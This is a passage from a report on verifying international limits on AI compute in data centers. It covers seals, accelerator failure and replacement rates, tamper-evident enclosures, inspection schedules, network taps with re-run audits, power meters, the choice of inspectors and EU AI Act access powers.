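Seals are cheaper than either. A seal across a rack door or a tray's release handle shows whether someone has opened it, but does not stop them from doing so. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) consider nuclear-style seals and round-the-clock video fairly simple to adapt to accelerators. They note that some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated, but think it would be hard to do this undetected to a large share of a data center's accelerators.

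None of these measures would reveal a firmware update that the operator sends over the management network, so the log of changes has to include software. The operator would declare each update with its digital fingerprint, and inspectors would read the memory chips in a sample of devices at the next visit.

### How many accelerators fail

The main obstacle to keeping equipment unchanged with rack seals is that accelerators fail, and every repair breaks a seal and gives the operator a chance to swap one chip for another. Which continuity measures are practical depends largely on the number of repairs, and published figures for that number differ by a factor of more than twenty.

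The high figure comes from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), in which Meta described training a large model on about 16,000 GPUs. Over 54 days, faulty GPUs interrupted training 148 times and faults in GPU memory interrupted it another 72 times. These 220 faults come to about four a day, equivalent to 9% of the GPUs failing each year. At that rate, the example facility would have about 25 failures a day. Meta's table gives 148 as 30.1% of the 419 unexpected interruptions, but it is 35%. The percentage is probably wrong, because the counts add up to 419. If the count were wrong instead, the example facility would have about 22 failures a day.

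Newer data from Meta support two estimates of GPU failures, one well below the Llama 3 figure and one close to it. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a job on about 32,000 GPUs. GPU memory and faulty GPU computation caused 30% of them. Assuming eight GPUs per server, that would mean about nine such failures a day among 100,000 GPUs. The paper also estimates that a job on 100,000 GPUs suffers a failure of some kind every 18 minutes, or 80 a day. If GPUs caused 30% of those too, they would account for 24 a day.

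All these figures count interruptions to a job, and many interruptions do not lead to a replacement. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from faults, cites a report on 19 large training jobs at ByteDance in which restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures. It also cites a smaller study, on 256 GPUs, in which the share was 73%. One bad machine can also cause many interruptions. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 cases of corrupted calculations to seven servers.

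*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) describes the same pattern at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications. Staff there clear many GPU errors with a reset or a reboot, and replace GPUs whose memory repeatedly fails to repair itself. This helps explain the centre's low replacement rate of 0.45% a year. At that rate, the example facility would replace little more than one GPU a day.

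| Evidence | What it counts | Daily rate for 100,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Interruptions from GPUs and their memory | 25 |
| Salpekar and colleagues, job on 32,000 GPUs | The same | 9 |
| Salpekar and colleagues, estimate for 100,000 GPUs | The same, assuming a 30% share | 24 |
| Supercomputing centre | GPUs physically replaced | 1 |

There would probably be 1 to 25 replacements a day, though some sites could have more. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month at IBM, with many cases needing repair by the vendor. If that rate applied to the example's 25,000 compute trays, technicians would deal with 16 to 41 trays a day. An agreement should therefore have a procedure that can handle 25 replacements a day, and the verifier should ask questions if the operator reports that many.

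Falsely declaring that a chip has failed is a convenient way to steal it. Suppose the operator declares 25 failures a day when only 450 accelerators a year need replacing. It could order replacements for all of them and keep almost 8,700 working accelerators a year, each recorded as failed.

### A procedure for replacements

The following procedure would leave a record of each replacement that the verifier could check:

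1. The operator logs the fault, with the rack, tray and chip identity, before anyone breaks a seal.
2. A technician opens the rack in view of two cameras, removes the tray and shows its label and the old seal's number.
3. The new part comes from the sealed room for spares. It answers a challenge over a direct cable, as in the initial inventory, before it joins the network.
4. The failed part goes into a locked cage, where it stays until inspectors examine it and either watch its destruction or seal it for return to the manufacturer.
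5. The technician fits a new numbered seal, and the log links the old identity, the new identity and both seal numbers.

The fourth step is the most difficult, because a dead accelerator may be unable to sign a challenge. The operator could put a replica or an older chip in the cage and keep the real one. Inspectors would have to identify the part from its board, the markings on its package and an X-ray of the dies inside. They could also open it if it is going to be destroyed anyway. The verifier could thus run destructive tests on failed accelerators without using up working ones. But the failed chips would not be a random sample, because the operator decides which ones to report as failed.

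Returning parts under warranty takes them out of the verifier's sight. The manufacturer would have to confirm receipt directly to the verifier, and a rival state might not trust that confirmation. Destroying the parts on site is simpler, but somebody would have to compensate the operator for the lost refund.

If each replacement took half an hour of an inspector's time, 25 a day would take more than 12 hours, enough to occupy two people full time. One a day would hardly justify keeping an inspector at the site. The operator could reduce the work by leaving failed trays switched off in their racks and replacing them in one supervised session a month. At 25 failures a day, each in a different tray, up to 750 trays would be out of service by the end of the month. Those trays would hold 3,000 accelerators, or 3% of the site's total, and the average loss over the month would be half that. Cui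 and colleagues estimate that large systems already need 5% to 20% spare capacity to cope with GPU failures, so some operators might accept the extra loss.

The failure rate also affects where to put the seals. Sealing each rack would take only 1,390 seals, but each repair would expose all 72 accelerators in the rack. With 25 repairs a day and no cameras, the verifier would lose continuity for 1,800 accelerators a day, and in less than two months for as many as the whole facility holds. Sealing each tray would limit the exposure to 100 accelerators a day but would take 25,000 seals. Rack seals are the better choice if cameras can show which tray the technician removed.

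### Secure enclosures

A more ambitious option is to put the equipment in an enclosure that detects tampering by itself. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design in which each accelerator sits in such an enclosure with a small processor that checks how the accelerator is used. If someone tampers with the enclosure, it erases the secret keys inside, including the one the chip uses to sign statements, and could also permanently disable the accelerator.

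Petrie and Aarne describe how a fine conductive mesh in the enclosure walls could reveal tampering. Sensors measure the mesh's electrical properties, which change if someone drills or cuts through it. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation or sudden changes in temperature. A battery keeps the sensors running when the power is off. Alternatively, the system can derive its secret key from the mesh, so damaging the mesh destroys the key. This needs no battery, but generating the key can take seconds, which may be too slow to stop some attacks.

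The enclosure can surround one chip, a circuit board, a tray, a rack or even a whole data center. Larger enclosures are quicker to design because they don't have to fit closely around a particular accelerator. They are also easier to attack because they have more surface to protect, and a single breach gives access to more chips. Reaching the circuits through an enclosure built into the chip package would probably take specialised equipment, such as a focused ion beam machine.

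An enclosure of any size has to let heat out, which is difficult because a modern accelerator gives off up to 1,200 watts. If the enclosure passes between the chip and its cold plate, it has to be very thin and conduct heat extremely well. If it surrounds both, coolant pipes have to pass through its wall. Designers could protect those openings, or keep a closed loop of coolant inside and transfer the heat to a second loop at the boundary. Air-cooled equipment needs larger openings, which Petrie and Aarne suggest filling with metallic foam that lets air through but blocks any direct path for a tool.

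Repair is the other obstacle, because an enclosure is most secure if nobody ever opens it. Designers can include spare accelerators and let the system keep running after a few fail. Petrie and Aarne expect this to be easier in NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks than in Google's grid layouts, where one failed device disrupts the routing of data. Whether this approach would work depends on which estimate of the failure rate is right.

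| Enclosure | Accelerators inside | Failures a year at 9% | Failures a year at 0.45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 1 | 0.09 | 0.005 |
| Tray | 4 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| Rack | 72 | 6.5 | 0.3 |
| Whole facility | 100,000 | 9,000 | 450 |

At the lower rate, a sealed rack would lose one or two accelerators in four years, and a couple of spares would be enough. At the higher rate, it would lose about 26, more than a third of its accelerators, unless restarts could bring most of them back. Operators already know their replacement rates, and publishing those rates would help settle this question more than further design work would.

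Petrie and Aarne believe that a state could probably compromise even the best enclosures available today. Only four devices on the market hold the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for equipment that protects secret keys. Nobody has publicly broken them, though researchers broke an older IBM device. The four are small security processors, and adapting their protection to an accelerator would mean handling far more heat. The value of such enclosures depends heavily on how much effort it takes to break each additional one, which is unknown. They add little if one discovery lets a state open every enclosure of the same design in minutes. If each chip takes a specialist a week, a state might extract a few keys but could not easily modify 1,000 accelerators.

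For a facility that inspectors can visit, an enclosure that only records tampering is probably better than one that also disables its contents. It may not need a battery or a self-destruct mechanism, and it should be faster to develop. False alarms would also do less damage. If one enclosure in a thousand gave a false alarm each year and destroyed its contents, the example facility would lose about 100 accelerators annually. Automatic disablement makes more sense where the verifier fears that the operator will openly abandon the agreement and keep using the chips.

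### How often inspectors would need to return

The time between inspections should depend on how quickly an operator could benefit from changing the equipment. Under the earlier assumptions about GB300 racks, one rack would reach the draft treaty's 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling in 80 days, and 1,000 accelerators would reach it in about six days.

Without reliable seals or cameras, the verifier has to rely on surprise visits. If these come at random, with an average gap of T days, and the accelerators are missing for D days, the chance that at least one visit falls within that period is:

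chance of a visit in time = 1 − e^(−D/T)

| Average gap between surprise visits | Missing for 6 days | Missing for 80 days | Missing for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 95% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1 week | 58% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 30 days | 18% | 93% | Almost 100% |
| 90 days | 6% | 59% | 98% |
| 180 days | 3% | 36% | 87% |

These are upper limits, because inspectors who arrive in time must still notice that accelerators are missing. If they check a sample large enough to reveal 1,000 missing accelerators, they would probably still miss the loss of a single rack's worth.

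Quarterly surprise visits are enough to catch an operator that permanently moves accelerators to another building, but they would rarely catch one that borrows 1,000 accelerators for a week. To catch that by inspection alone, the verifier would have to visit every other day, and it might as well station inspectors at the site, as the parties to the INF Treaty did at each other's missile plants.

With joint gate monitoring, overlapping cameras and rack seals in place, the purpose of visits would change to checking whether the monitoring has worked. If somebody secretly opened 14 racks, inspectors would have a 95% chance of finding at least one broken or replaced seal by checking about 270 of the 1,390 racks. At a minute per rack, this would take less than five hours. A reasonable schedule would be one such visit every three months and a fresh sample of 300 accelerators once a year. The annual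 sample matters because it does not depend on the seals, which the operator may have learned to defeat.

The IAEA's workload suggests that inspectors can manage with few visits when they have permanent cameras and seals on site. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that the agency, which has this equipment at declared sites, carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, or a little over two per facility. In their database of 33 arms control treaties, inspectors from international institutions use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors whom states send to each other. Two rival states that wanted to inspect each other's data centers would therefore have fewer precedents for remote monitoring.

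If the verifier has cameras at the gates but none in the halls, monthly surprise visits would be a sensible compromise. The gate cameras would record equipment leaving the site, and inspectors would look for equipment that had moved within it.

### When a seal or camera fails

Seals can tear and cameras can break without anyone cheating. If 1% of the rack seals at the example facility failed by accident each year, that would be 14 incidents, or roughly one a month. Treating each as a violation would soon make the agreement unworkable. But if the verifier excused every failure as an accident, the operator could break a seal whenever it wanted.

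If a camera or seal fails, the verifier should treat the equipment it covered as unverified until inspectors have checked it again. Overlapping coverage makes these rechecks rarely necessary. If one camera stops working but a neighbouring camera still shows the same racks, the verifier only needs to have the broken camera repaired. If a seal breaks on a rack that stayed in full view, the verifier can easily use the footage to find out what happened.

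If a power fault instead disables every camera covering a row of 20 racks, the operator should report it at once and stop all work in the row. The verifier can immediately challenge the row's 1,440 accelerators electronically, which would expose any that have gone offline. Inspectors would still need to visit, because the operator could be forwarding the challenges to another site. Directly testing about 55 of the row's 360 trays would give them a 95% chance of detecting a diversion of 18 trays, the equivalent of one rack. They should arrive within four days, because all 20 racks could reach the 10²⁴ threshold in that time if the operator had moved them elsewhere.

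Petrie and Aarne suggest that each enclosure regularly send a message that all is well, so that failures are noticed sooner. Cameras and electronic seals could do the same. The verifier would investigate any missed message, even if the operator had reported nothing.

A pattern of seal failures is often more informative than any single failure. If accidental failures average 14 a year, fewer than one month in a hundred would have five or more by chance. Five in a month, all in one hall and shortly before a delivery of spare parts, would justify recounting the whole hall and opening a formal investigation. The agreement should set such thresholds in advance, so that inspectors can return to the hall without accusing anyone.

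## Can monitoring equipment be built so that both sides can inspect it?

Cameras and seals can show that nobody has touched an accelerator, but not what it is computing. If the example facility is allowed to answer users' requests but not to train models, the verifier needs devices that observe the computation. Each side has reason to distrust a device from the other. The verifier fears that the operator has altered the monitor to report only permitted work, while the operator fears that it leaks model weights, customers' data or trade secrets. A single device that both trust is hard to build because inspectors cannot show that a complex chip contains nothing hidden.

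Cankaya proposes a way around this in the working paper that advised against pursuing jointly trusted processors, published on 23 June 2026. The proposal is a reference architecture, a general design for others to criticise and build on. Both sides inspect only the parts simple enough to inspect. For everything else, each side relies on its own computers and compares their results with the other side's. Cankaya wants the equipment to fit existing data centers, take weeks or months to deploy, and cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%.

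### From a user's request to a verdict

The design separates recording from checking. For one request to an AI model, the steps are as follows:

1. The request enters the facility through an optical fibre, and the answer leaves the same way. A network tap on the fibre copies the traffic and computes a fingerprint of each group of packets, the small units in which networks carry data.
2. The tap sends only the fingerprints to the verifier. The operator receives an identical copy and recomputes the fingerprints from its own record of the traffic, to confirm that nothing else left with them.
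3. The operator keeps the traffic itself, or a way to reproduce it, and writes a manifest that links each fingerprint to a job.
4. At any later time, the verifier picks fingerprints at random. It sends its choice over a one-way link to the auditing environment, a small group of isolated computers inside the operator's facility.
5. The operator supplies the matching data. Each side's computer checks that the data produces the recorded fingerprints, re-runs the job, and looks for violations of the rules.
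6. The computers compare their verdicts, and a short result leaves the auditing environment only if they agree.

The operator fails the check if it cannot produce the data or if the data does not match its fingerprint. If the re-run gives a different output, the operator may have misdescribed the job or the equipment may be faulty, so the two sides investigate. They also investigate if their computers give different results.

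Random checks work because the fingerprints fix the record before the operator knows which parts the verifier will choose. By Cankaya's figures, if 0.1% of records are false, 3,000 checks have a 95% chance of catching at least one, whatever the size of the facility. He assumes that a fleet of 200,000 GPUs handles 17 billion requests a day. At that rate, the example facility might handle 8.5 billion, and the verifier would re-run one in 2.8 million.

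Re-running AI jobs takes a fast accelerator, which is too complex for either side to trust fully. Cankaya therefore proposes giving each side a small, simple computer that controls the accelerator. This computer sends the accelerator the inputs but withholds the operator's claimed output, then compares the two outputs itself. An altered accelerator cannot fake a match if it has no information about the claimed output. He recommends at least three sets of computers from separate supply chains: one that the operator trusts, one that the verifier trusts, and one from a third party. All of this equipment might fit in three racks.

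Cankaya would replace the auditing environment with zero-knowledge proofs if they become practical. These let the operator prove that a job ran as described without revealing the data, so the verifier's computers would never handle it. He cites a system that took 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens (word fragments). Ten GPUs at that speed could check about 1,100 requests a day. If every proof succeeded, the verifier could be 95% confident that no more than 0.28% of requests were false. But proofs take longer for larger models, and they do not yet reproduce the rounding errors of real AI hardware exactly.

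### What inspectors can examine and what they can only compare

The parts that both sides have to inspect are optical. An optical splitter divides the light from one fibre among two or more other fibres. In the simplest type, the manufacturer fuses the glass cores of the fibres together, so the splitter has no chip, software or power supply. A one-way link, or data diode, has a laser at one end and only a light detector at the other. The operator can add splitters to confirm that no light travels back.

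Cankaya expects inspectors to be able to check a splitter with a microscope. If they can verify a part only by destroying it, the design should let staff replace it quickly, so that either side can take it to a laboratory at a moment's notice. The side that did not supply the parts should choose which of those in use to test.

Digital parts need a different approach, because inspectors can't learn enough by opening them. Suppose the verifier supplies the chip that computes the fingerprints. The operator recomputes them, and any difference would show that the chip was sending something else. The operator also passes the fingerprints through its own transmitter, which converts the light to an electrical signal and back and changes the timing, so that neither the light nor the timing can carry a hidden message. Another splitter returns a copy of the transmitter's output to the verifier's device,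 which checks that the transmitter hasn't changed the fingerprints.

Matching fingerprints do not prove that the tap is on the right cable or that data has no other way out. The design relies on physical inspection to check the installation, which is the part that Cankaya's paper describes in least detail. The paper leaves secure installation out of scope and lists how to install and power the taps as open questions.

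He does specify what he assumes about physical security, in three lists.

| Treatment | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Monitored continuously | People entering and leaving, and the devices they handle; suspicious radio or sound signals from the servers; the cabling of the verifier's taps and sensors; the outside perimeter |
| Inspected occasionally, at random | Splitters, one-way links and other analog parts that the design depends on; whether the verifier's analog sensors work as specified; who made each device; any seals |
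| Never trusted, even after inspection | Any chip-based device that the side relying on it did not make and assemble in its own country; any software that this side did not write itself, unless someone can formally prove it correct |

The radio and sound sensors belong to the verifier, but they send it only an alarm. Both sides test them, because a faulty sensor could miss a violation or raise constant false alarms.

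The ban on foreign chips is demanding because each side would need domestic factories for the simple computers that make the comparisons. The United States and China could probably manage this with older chip technology, but many smaller states would have to rely on an ally.

### The Secure Gateway Device

Cankaya and colleagues published a more detailed design for the tap in April 2026. Their Secure Gateway Device would sit between the point where the facility decrypts outside traffic and the internal network that carries it to the accelerators. The device is meant to make it infeasible to send a hidden job's results out unnoticed through the tapped cables, but it would not stop the job from running.

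Besides computing fingerprints, the device removes places where ordinary traffic could carry hidden messages. Each packet's header contains its address and other delivery information, but some fields can take many values without affecting delivery. The device overwrites these fields with random numbers that both sides help generate. It also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule. Other researchers have built such devices, called active wardens, but they assumed that a single owner would trust the device. In the new design, splitters let both sides confirm that the warden used the agreed numbers.

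Cankaya and colleagues estimate how much data the operator would have to store for 100,000 accelerators of the H100's generation. They make the deliberately pessimistic assumptions that the accelerators together produce 200 million tokens a second and that each token leaves in its own packet of about 200 bytes. A year of this traffic comes to 1,260 petabytes, about three times what all the local drives in the example facility hold. Hard drives to store it would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data center.

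The verifier would store up to 200 petabytes of fingerprints, or 2 petabytes if each fingerprint covered 100 packets. Grouping packets also protects the operator, because anyone could work out a single word from its fingerprint by trying every likely word.

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, with the parts costing less than the salaries. That seems plausible, but it does not cover the security testing or manufacturing that a treaty would require. Their software simulation has so far processed about 39 megabits per second. A typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits per second, roughly 2,500 times as much. Wardens have reached that speed on reprogrammed network switches, but Cankaya knows of none that has reached it on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture.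 He would prefer an FPGA because it can do the job without software.

The hardware firm Amodo Design bench-tested the fingerprinting on faster links, at 400 gigabits per second, and reports the results in *Network Traffic Hashing*. A 32-core server kept up when packets were 1,500 bytes or longer. A more compact NVIDIA network processor reached only about 162 gigabits per second. No method kept up when packets were 512 bytes or less. Answers streamed one token at a time travel in small packets, but the operator could send several tokens together or split the traffic among more servers.

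The fastest methods in these tests also use a secret key, and they do not protect against forgery by someone who holds it. This is a problem for Cankaya's design, because the operator recomputes every fingerprint and so would need the key. The one keyless method that Amodo Design tested kept up only when packets were 9,000 bytes long.

Using one monitoring server per link would be affordable at the edge of the building, but doing the same for the example's 100,000 interconnect cables would require four times as many monitoring servers as compute trays. Amodo Design thinks this approach is unlikely to be acceptable for schemes with more than 10,000 links, and plans to test an FPGA next.

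Getting the same AI output twice is a harder problem. Accelerators round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them, so an honest re-run may not match the original. A verifier that tolerates small differences also leaves some room for hidden data. Cankaya argues that an exact match is possible if the operator records the chip model, the model weights, how it divided the model among chips, the software versions, and how many requests it processed together. Only the number of requests changes during normal operation.

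He has demonstrated exact reproduction for a model with 4 billion parameters. Cankaya and colleagues add that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has released software that gives repeatable results in a large commercial model, apparently with little loss of speed. The network traffic must also be reproducible if the operator does not store it. Amodo Design says the most important open question is what exactly to fingerprint.

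### Power meters, other sensors and features built into chips

Power meters are easier to add than taps, because electricians can clamp them around existing cables. They also reveal much less about the operator's data. Inspectors have to check that the meters are accurate and cover every feed to the racks. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, power readings were enough to detect most training.

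Meters are too imprecise to account for all of a facility's computing. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* sets a target of estimating computing from power use to within 10% on H100s. At the example facility, an error of that size would leave up to 7.2 million chip-hours a month unaccounted for, ten times as many as a 1% error in the chip count.

Electronics also give off weak radio signals as they work. *AI Verification*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggests attaching monitors for these signals to systems that inspectors have already verified, to help show that those systems remain compliant. The signals from 18 compute trays in one rack would probably overlap, so this approach may suit isolated devices better than a full data hall.

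Cankaya proposes a timed memory check as an optional addition to the taps. The verifier fills a machine's memory with random data, then asks for randomly chosen pieces of it. A quick, correct answer shows that the data still fills the memory, leaving no room for anything else. Filling the main memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their drives would take hours, so the operator would lose working time. The verifier must also be able to tell whether a reply came from the server's own memory or from a neighbouring server's. Cankaya knows of no demonstration of this over a network.

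Monitoring features built into accelerators need no extra boxes or cables, but the operator cannot add them to chips made without them, and new AI hardware takes years to develop. Rival states would also have to examine the silicon and firmware that produce every signed statement.

| Monitor | Fitting it to an existing site | Main work for inspectors | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network taps and re-running | Possible; may need new cabling | Every cable out of the monitored area; optical parts | Many components in use; no complete system |
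| Power meters | Easiest | Accuracy; coverage of every feed | Meters in routine use; training detector tested in simulation |
| Radio-emission monitors | Possible | Placement; a reading from a verified system | Proposal for AI systems |
| Timed memory checks | Possible; probes may need to sit close to servers | Probe position; each machine's full memory capacity | Early experiments |
| Features built into chips | Only if the chips already have them | Silicon, firmware and keys | On sale, but unproven between rival states |

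Power meters would be the sensible first step for an agreement that had to start soon. Inspectors could use them to identify suspicious halls while engineers developed the taps. A site licensed for some training runs but not others would still need the taps.

### Accepting an installed monitor

A good design can still fail if someone installs it badly. Before relying on a monitor, the two sides would have to agree that it passes five checks:

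1. The design is the approved one. Both sides compare the device with drawings, parts lists and circuit descriptions that they have already reviewed, including the source of its power.
2. The parts are correct. They examine every splitter and one-way link, and confirm which side made each digital part.
3. Every outside cable is covered. Inspectors trace each cable that leaves the monitored area and confirm that it passes through a tap.
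4. There is no bypass. They search the boundary for undeclared cables and openings, and test the radio and sound sensors and the filters on the power lines.
5. Both sides can reproduce the outputs. They send agreed test data through each tap and compare fingerprints, then run a known AI job and repeat it in the auditing environment.

Inspectors can check a sample of the accelerators, because an operator would have to divert many of them to gain much. They initially have to check every cable, because a single untapped fibre could defeat the whole arrangement. Continuous monitoring can then show whether anyone has changed the cabling.

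The amount of work depends on where the boundary is drawn. If taps are placed only at the edge of the example facility, few cables cross the boundary, but inspectors have to rule out every other route out of a large building. Cankaya suggests that monitored areas could be as small as a few hundred accelerators if those accelerators only answer users' requests. Dividing the facility into groups of four racks, with 288 accelerators each, would create about 350 groups, and each would need at least one tap.

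Inspectors can easily walk around four racks and see where every pipe and cable goes, but they would have to confirm that none of the interconnect cables runs to another group. At one minute per cable, ten inspectors would need about four weeks to trace all 100,000. An operator that planned for this could make the work much faster by putting each group's switches next to its racks and using short, visible cables.

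Monitoring training would require either a monitored area as large as the training cluster or taps on the internal network. Cankaya explains in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that an internal tap captures traffic at its own level of the network and traffic going to higher levels, but can miss traffic at lower levels. For example, a tap on the links between racks would not record traffic between accelerators in the same rack. In the online discussion of his design, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute*, he suggests starting with checks on inference (answering users' requests) and audits of finished models until checks on training are ready.

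The fourth check needs a measurable limit on hidden communication, because nobody can show that there is none. Cankaya thinks keeping it below kilobits per second is much more achievable. The auditing environment needs a far stricter limit, because the verifier's own computers handle the operator's data there, and even a few bits could matter. Existing shielded rooms and power-line filters are designed to leak almost nothing, but manufacturers make the best filters in small numbers, mostly by hand. Fitting 350 groups would require cheaper, mass-produced equipment.

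Agreed test data cannot show how often the system will fail in normal use, so the two sides should run a trial period before the system's results count. During the trial, they should record how often harmless faults cause mismatches and what causes those faults. Otherwise, the first mismatch after the agreement takes effect could be a random computer error that looks like a violation.

The evidence for the five checks is uneven.

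| Check | What engineers have tested or used | What exists only on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Approved design | Software simulation of the Secure Gateway Device | A finished hardware design for both sides to approve |
| Correct parts | Splitters and taps in commercial networks | Joint inspection by rival states |
| Every outside cable covered | Ordinary tap installation | Secure installation across a large AI data center |
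| No bypass | Shielding and filters for secret facilities | Affordable protection at the scale of the example |
| Reproducible outputs | Fingerprinting on a test bench; exact re-runs of a small model | Rival states' computers checking each other in an auditing environment |

Companies have considerable experience with taps. Cankaya cites the German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse, which used 60 devices to copy and timestamp traffic on its network in Frankfurt. Stock exchange regulators also expect some traders to hide what they are doing. But an exchange controls its own building and chooses its own equipment, so it does not face a verifier's problem of installing equipment inside a rival's data center.

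Amodo Design has graded progress on the engineering work this approach needs. According to Lucid Computing, it rates tap installation, physical security and audits, and the security of the computers that re-run jobs as "not on track". Adversarial testing of the re-runs has not started. Amodo Design sells engineering in this field and has little reason to understate progress, so the low grades deserve some weight. *Fides*, an open-source software project that tries out parts of the approach, classes six areas of the work as entirely physical, including tap installation, audits and shielding, so better software will not resolve them.

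Two pilots should produce better evidence. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* says the firm is building a system with taps and re-runs on a rack of NVIDIA H200s. In an 18-month project, the startup Lucid Computing is fitting several kinds of monitor to two eight-GPU servers at a government-funded research institute, where the monitors will run alongside real work. The institute will plan attacks on the system without showing Lucid the plan in advance, and the results will be public even if the monitors fail. Besides the 10% target for power, Lucid aims to detect any unauthorised move of the GPUs and any network traffic above approved limits, and to fix every serious vulnerability the tests reveal.

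*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify rules on data center AI within a few years if they made a serious effort. That is a reasonable estimate for the devices, given how many of the components exist, but installation could take longer. Lucid says its 16-GPU system will not be good enough for a treaty, and that nobody has worked out how to scale it to 100,000 accelerators. It expects the hardest parts to be handling the number of devices on the cables and confirming that people have installed them correctly.

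## Who would inspect, and how would the operator's secrets be protected?

Every check described so far depends on inspectors whom the operator will let into the building and whose findings the verifier will believe. It is hard to meet both conditions because a state would most readily believe its own inspectors, and a rival would least want those inspectors near its equipment.

### Four kinds of inspector

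The main candidates are rival states inspecting each other, an international body, a national regulator and accredited private auditors. The best data on governments' past choices come from an Uppsala University database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties, dating from 1959 to 2015. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that bilateral treaties had states inspect each other 95% of the time and used an institution's inspectors 5% of the time. Multilateral treaties used an institution's inspectors 47% of the time.

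These figures show what negotiators agreed to, not how well it worked. But the pattern makes practical sense, because two states can arrange visits between themselves, whereas 20 states that all inspected one another would have to manage 380 pairings of inspector and host. Findings from a neutral staff are also harder to dismiss as politically motivated.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new inspectorate for a multilateral AI treaty. They would model it on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has about 100 international civil servants enforcing the chemical weapons ban. The new inspectorate would do most of its monitoring remotely, using data on power grids, chip exports and cloud services. Inspectors would visit the most important sites routinely, and other sites when the data showed an anomaly or a member state requested a visit.

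Under a proposal from a two-day research event, some anomalies would trigger a visit automatically. In past treaties, a state had to accuse another before a challenge inspection could take place, and states tend not to accuse one that has a powerful ally. Automatic triggers would avoid that problem, but the proposal does not say how to set them. An agreement between only the United States and China could start sooner with reciprocal visits, since each side would know that if it refused access, it could lose access to the other's sites.

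A national regulator has the clearest legal authority over companies in its own country. Other states could rely on that regulator instead of checking facilities directly, an arrangement *Verification for International AI Governance* calls indirect verification. Operators tend to prefer this because it protects their secrets, but it gives verifiers less reliable information. One compromise is for states to send experts to review each other's regulators, as members of the Financial Action Task Force do for anti-money-laundering rules.

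Regulators may also fail to follow up. The US Commerce Department's inspector general examined checks on sensitive goods already shipped to China and Hong Kong (Commerce OIG, 2026). Managers at BIS, the export control agency, had not made sure that the open checks the inspector general reviewed took place, and they did not always review completed checks on time. BIS accepted the inspector general's recommendations and is working on them.

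Private auditors could add capacity. In *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, Grunewald describes a proposal he developed with Onni Aarne, a fellow researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Under the proposal, importers of AI chips would have to hire a BIS-accredited auditor. BIS would approve each auditor's plan and could penalise an auditor that failed to carry it out. Accounting firms, testing companies and chip manufacturers could apply for accreditation.

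The plan calls for about 70 inspections a month for every million chips, with more frequent visits to larger sites. Grunewald estimates that this would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months. The inspections would cost about $2.5 million a year, or roughly $3,000 each. BIS would need 6 to 14 staff to run the programme. It now has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, and makes about 1,500 checks a year on all controlled goods.

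This arrangement is weak because the importer chooses and pays the auditor, who may worry about losing the next contract. In *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution*, Palmarozzo (2023) compared ways of staffing audits of a global clothing brand's suppliers and found that the brand's own auditors recorded more violations than outside auditors. One clothing brand is limited evidence about data centers, but it suggests that inspectors should work directly for the party that wants accurate findings. If that is too expensive, importers could pay into a fund and BIS could assign the auditors.

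| Inspector | Main advantage | Main weakness | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival state | The verifier trusts its own staff | Greatest risk of spying | Agreement between two states |
| International body | Findings carry more weight with other states | Slow to set up; needs its own experts | Agreement among many states |
| National regulator | Legal authority at home | Foreign states may doubt its independence | Domestic rules |
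| Accredited auditor | Can expand quickly | May depend on the operator for income | Export controls and routine checks |

### What the EU can demand

The EU's extensive new powers over AI companies apply to models, not buildings. Under the AI Act, the EU's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model to check compliance when the information it has requested is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks (current wording on the European Commission's *Article 92* page). The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. Providers that refuse face fines (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

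Detailed rules followed in July. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) says access may extend to model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, and may include every level of access the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging of what the evaluators do.

An evaluator with that much access might be able to see how many accelerators a model is running on. But the duty falls on the model's provider, which may rent its computing from another company. The articles on access give no express right to enter a building, count racks or open a server. If the operator of the example facility only hosted other companies' models, these articles would give the Commission no clear basis for inspecting the facility. A law meant to enforce a cap on compute would have to place duties on the facility's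 owner and state who may enter, what they may open and how much notice they must give.

### What an inspector could learn by accident

*Verification for International AI Governance* suggests that inspections can protect the operator's secrets. An inspector using only human senses would see the building's layout, the hardware and its connections, which are what the inspection is meant to check. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspectors at far more sensitive sites under the INF Treaty. These are good reasons to let inspectors walk past closed racks, but more thorough inspections use X-rays, firmware copies, cable schedules and asset databases, which could reveal much more.

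| Secret | How an inspector might learn it | Possible protection |
|---|---|---|
| Chip and board layouts | Photographs and X-rays of opened trays | Images stay on site; software reports only differences from the approved design |
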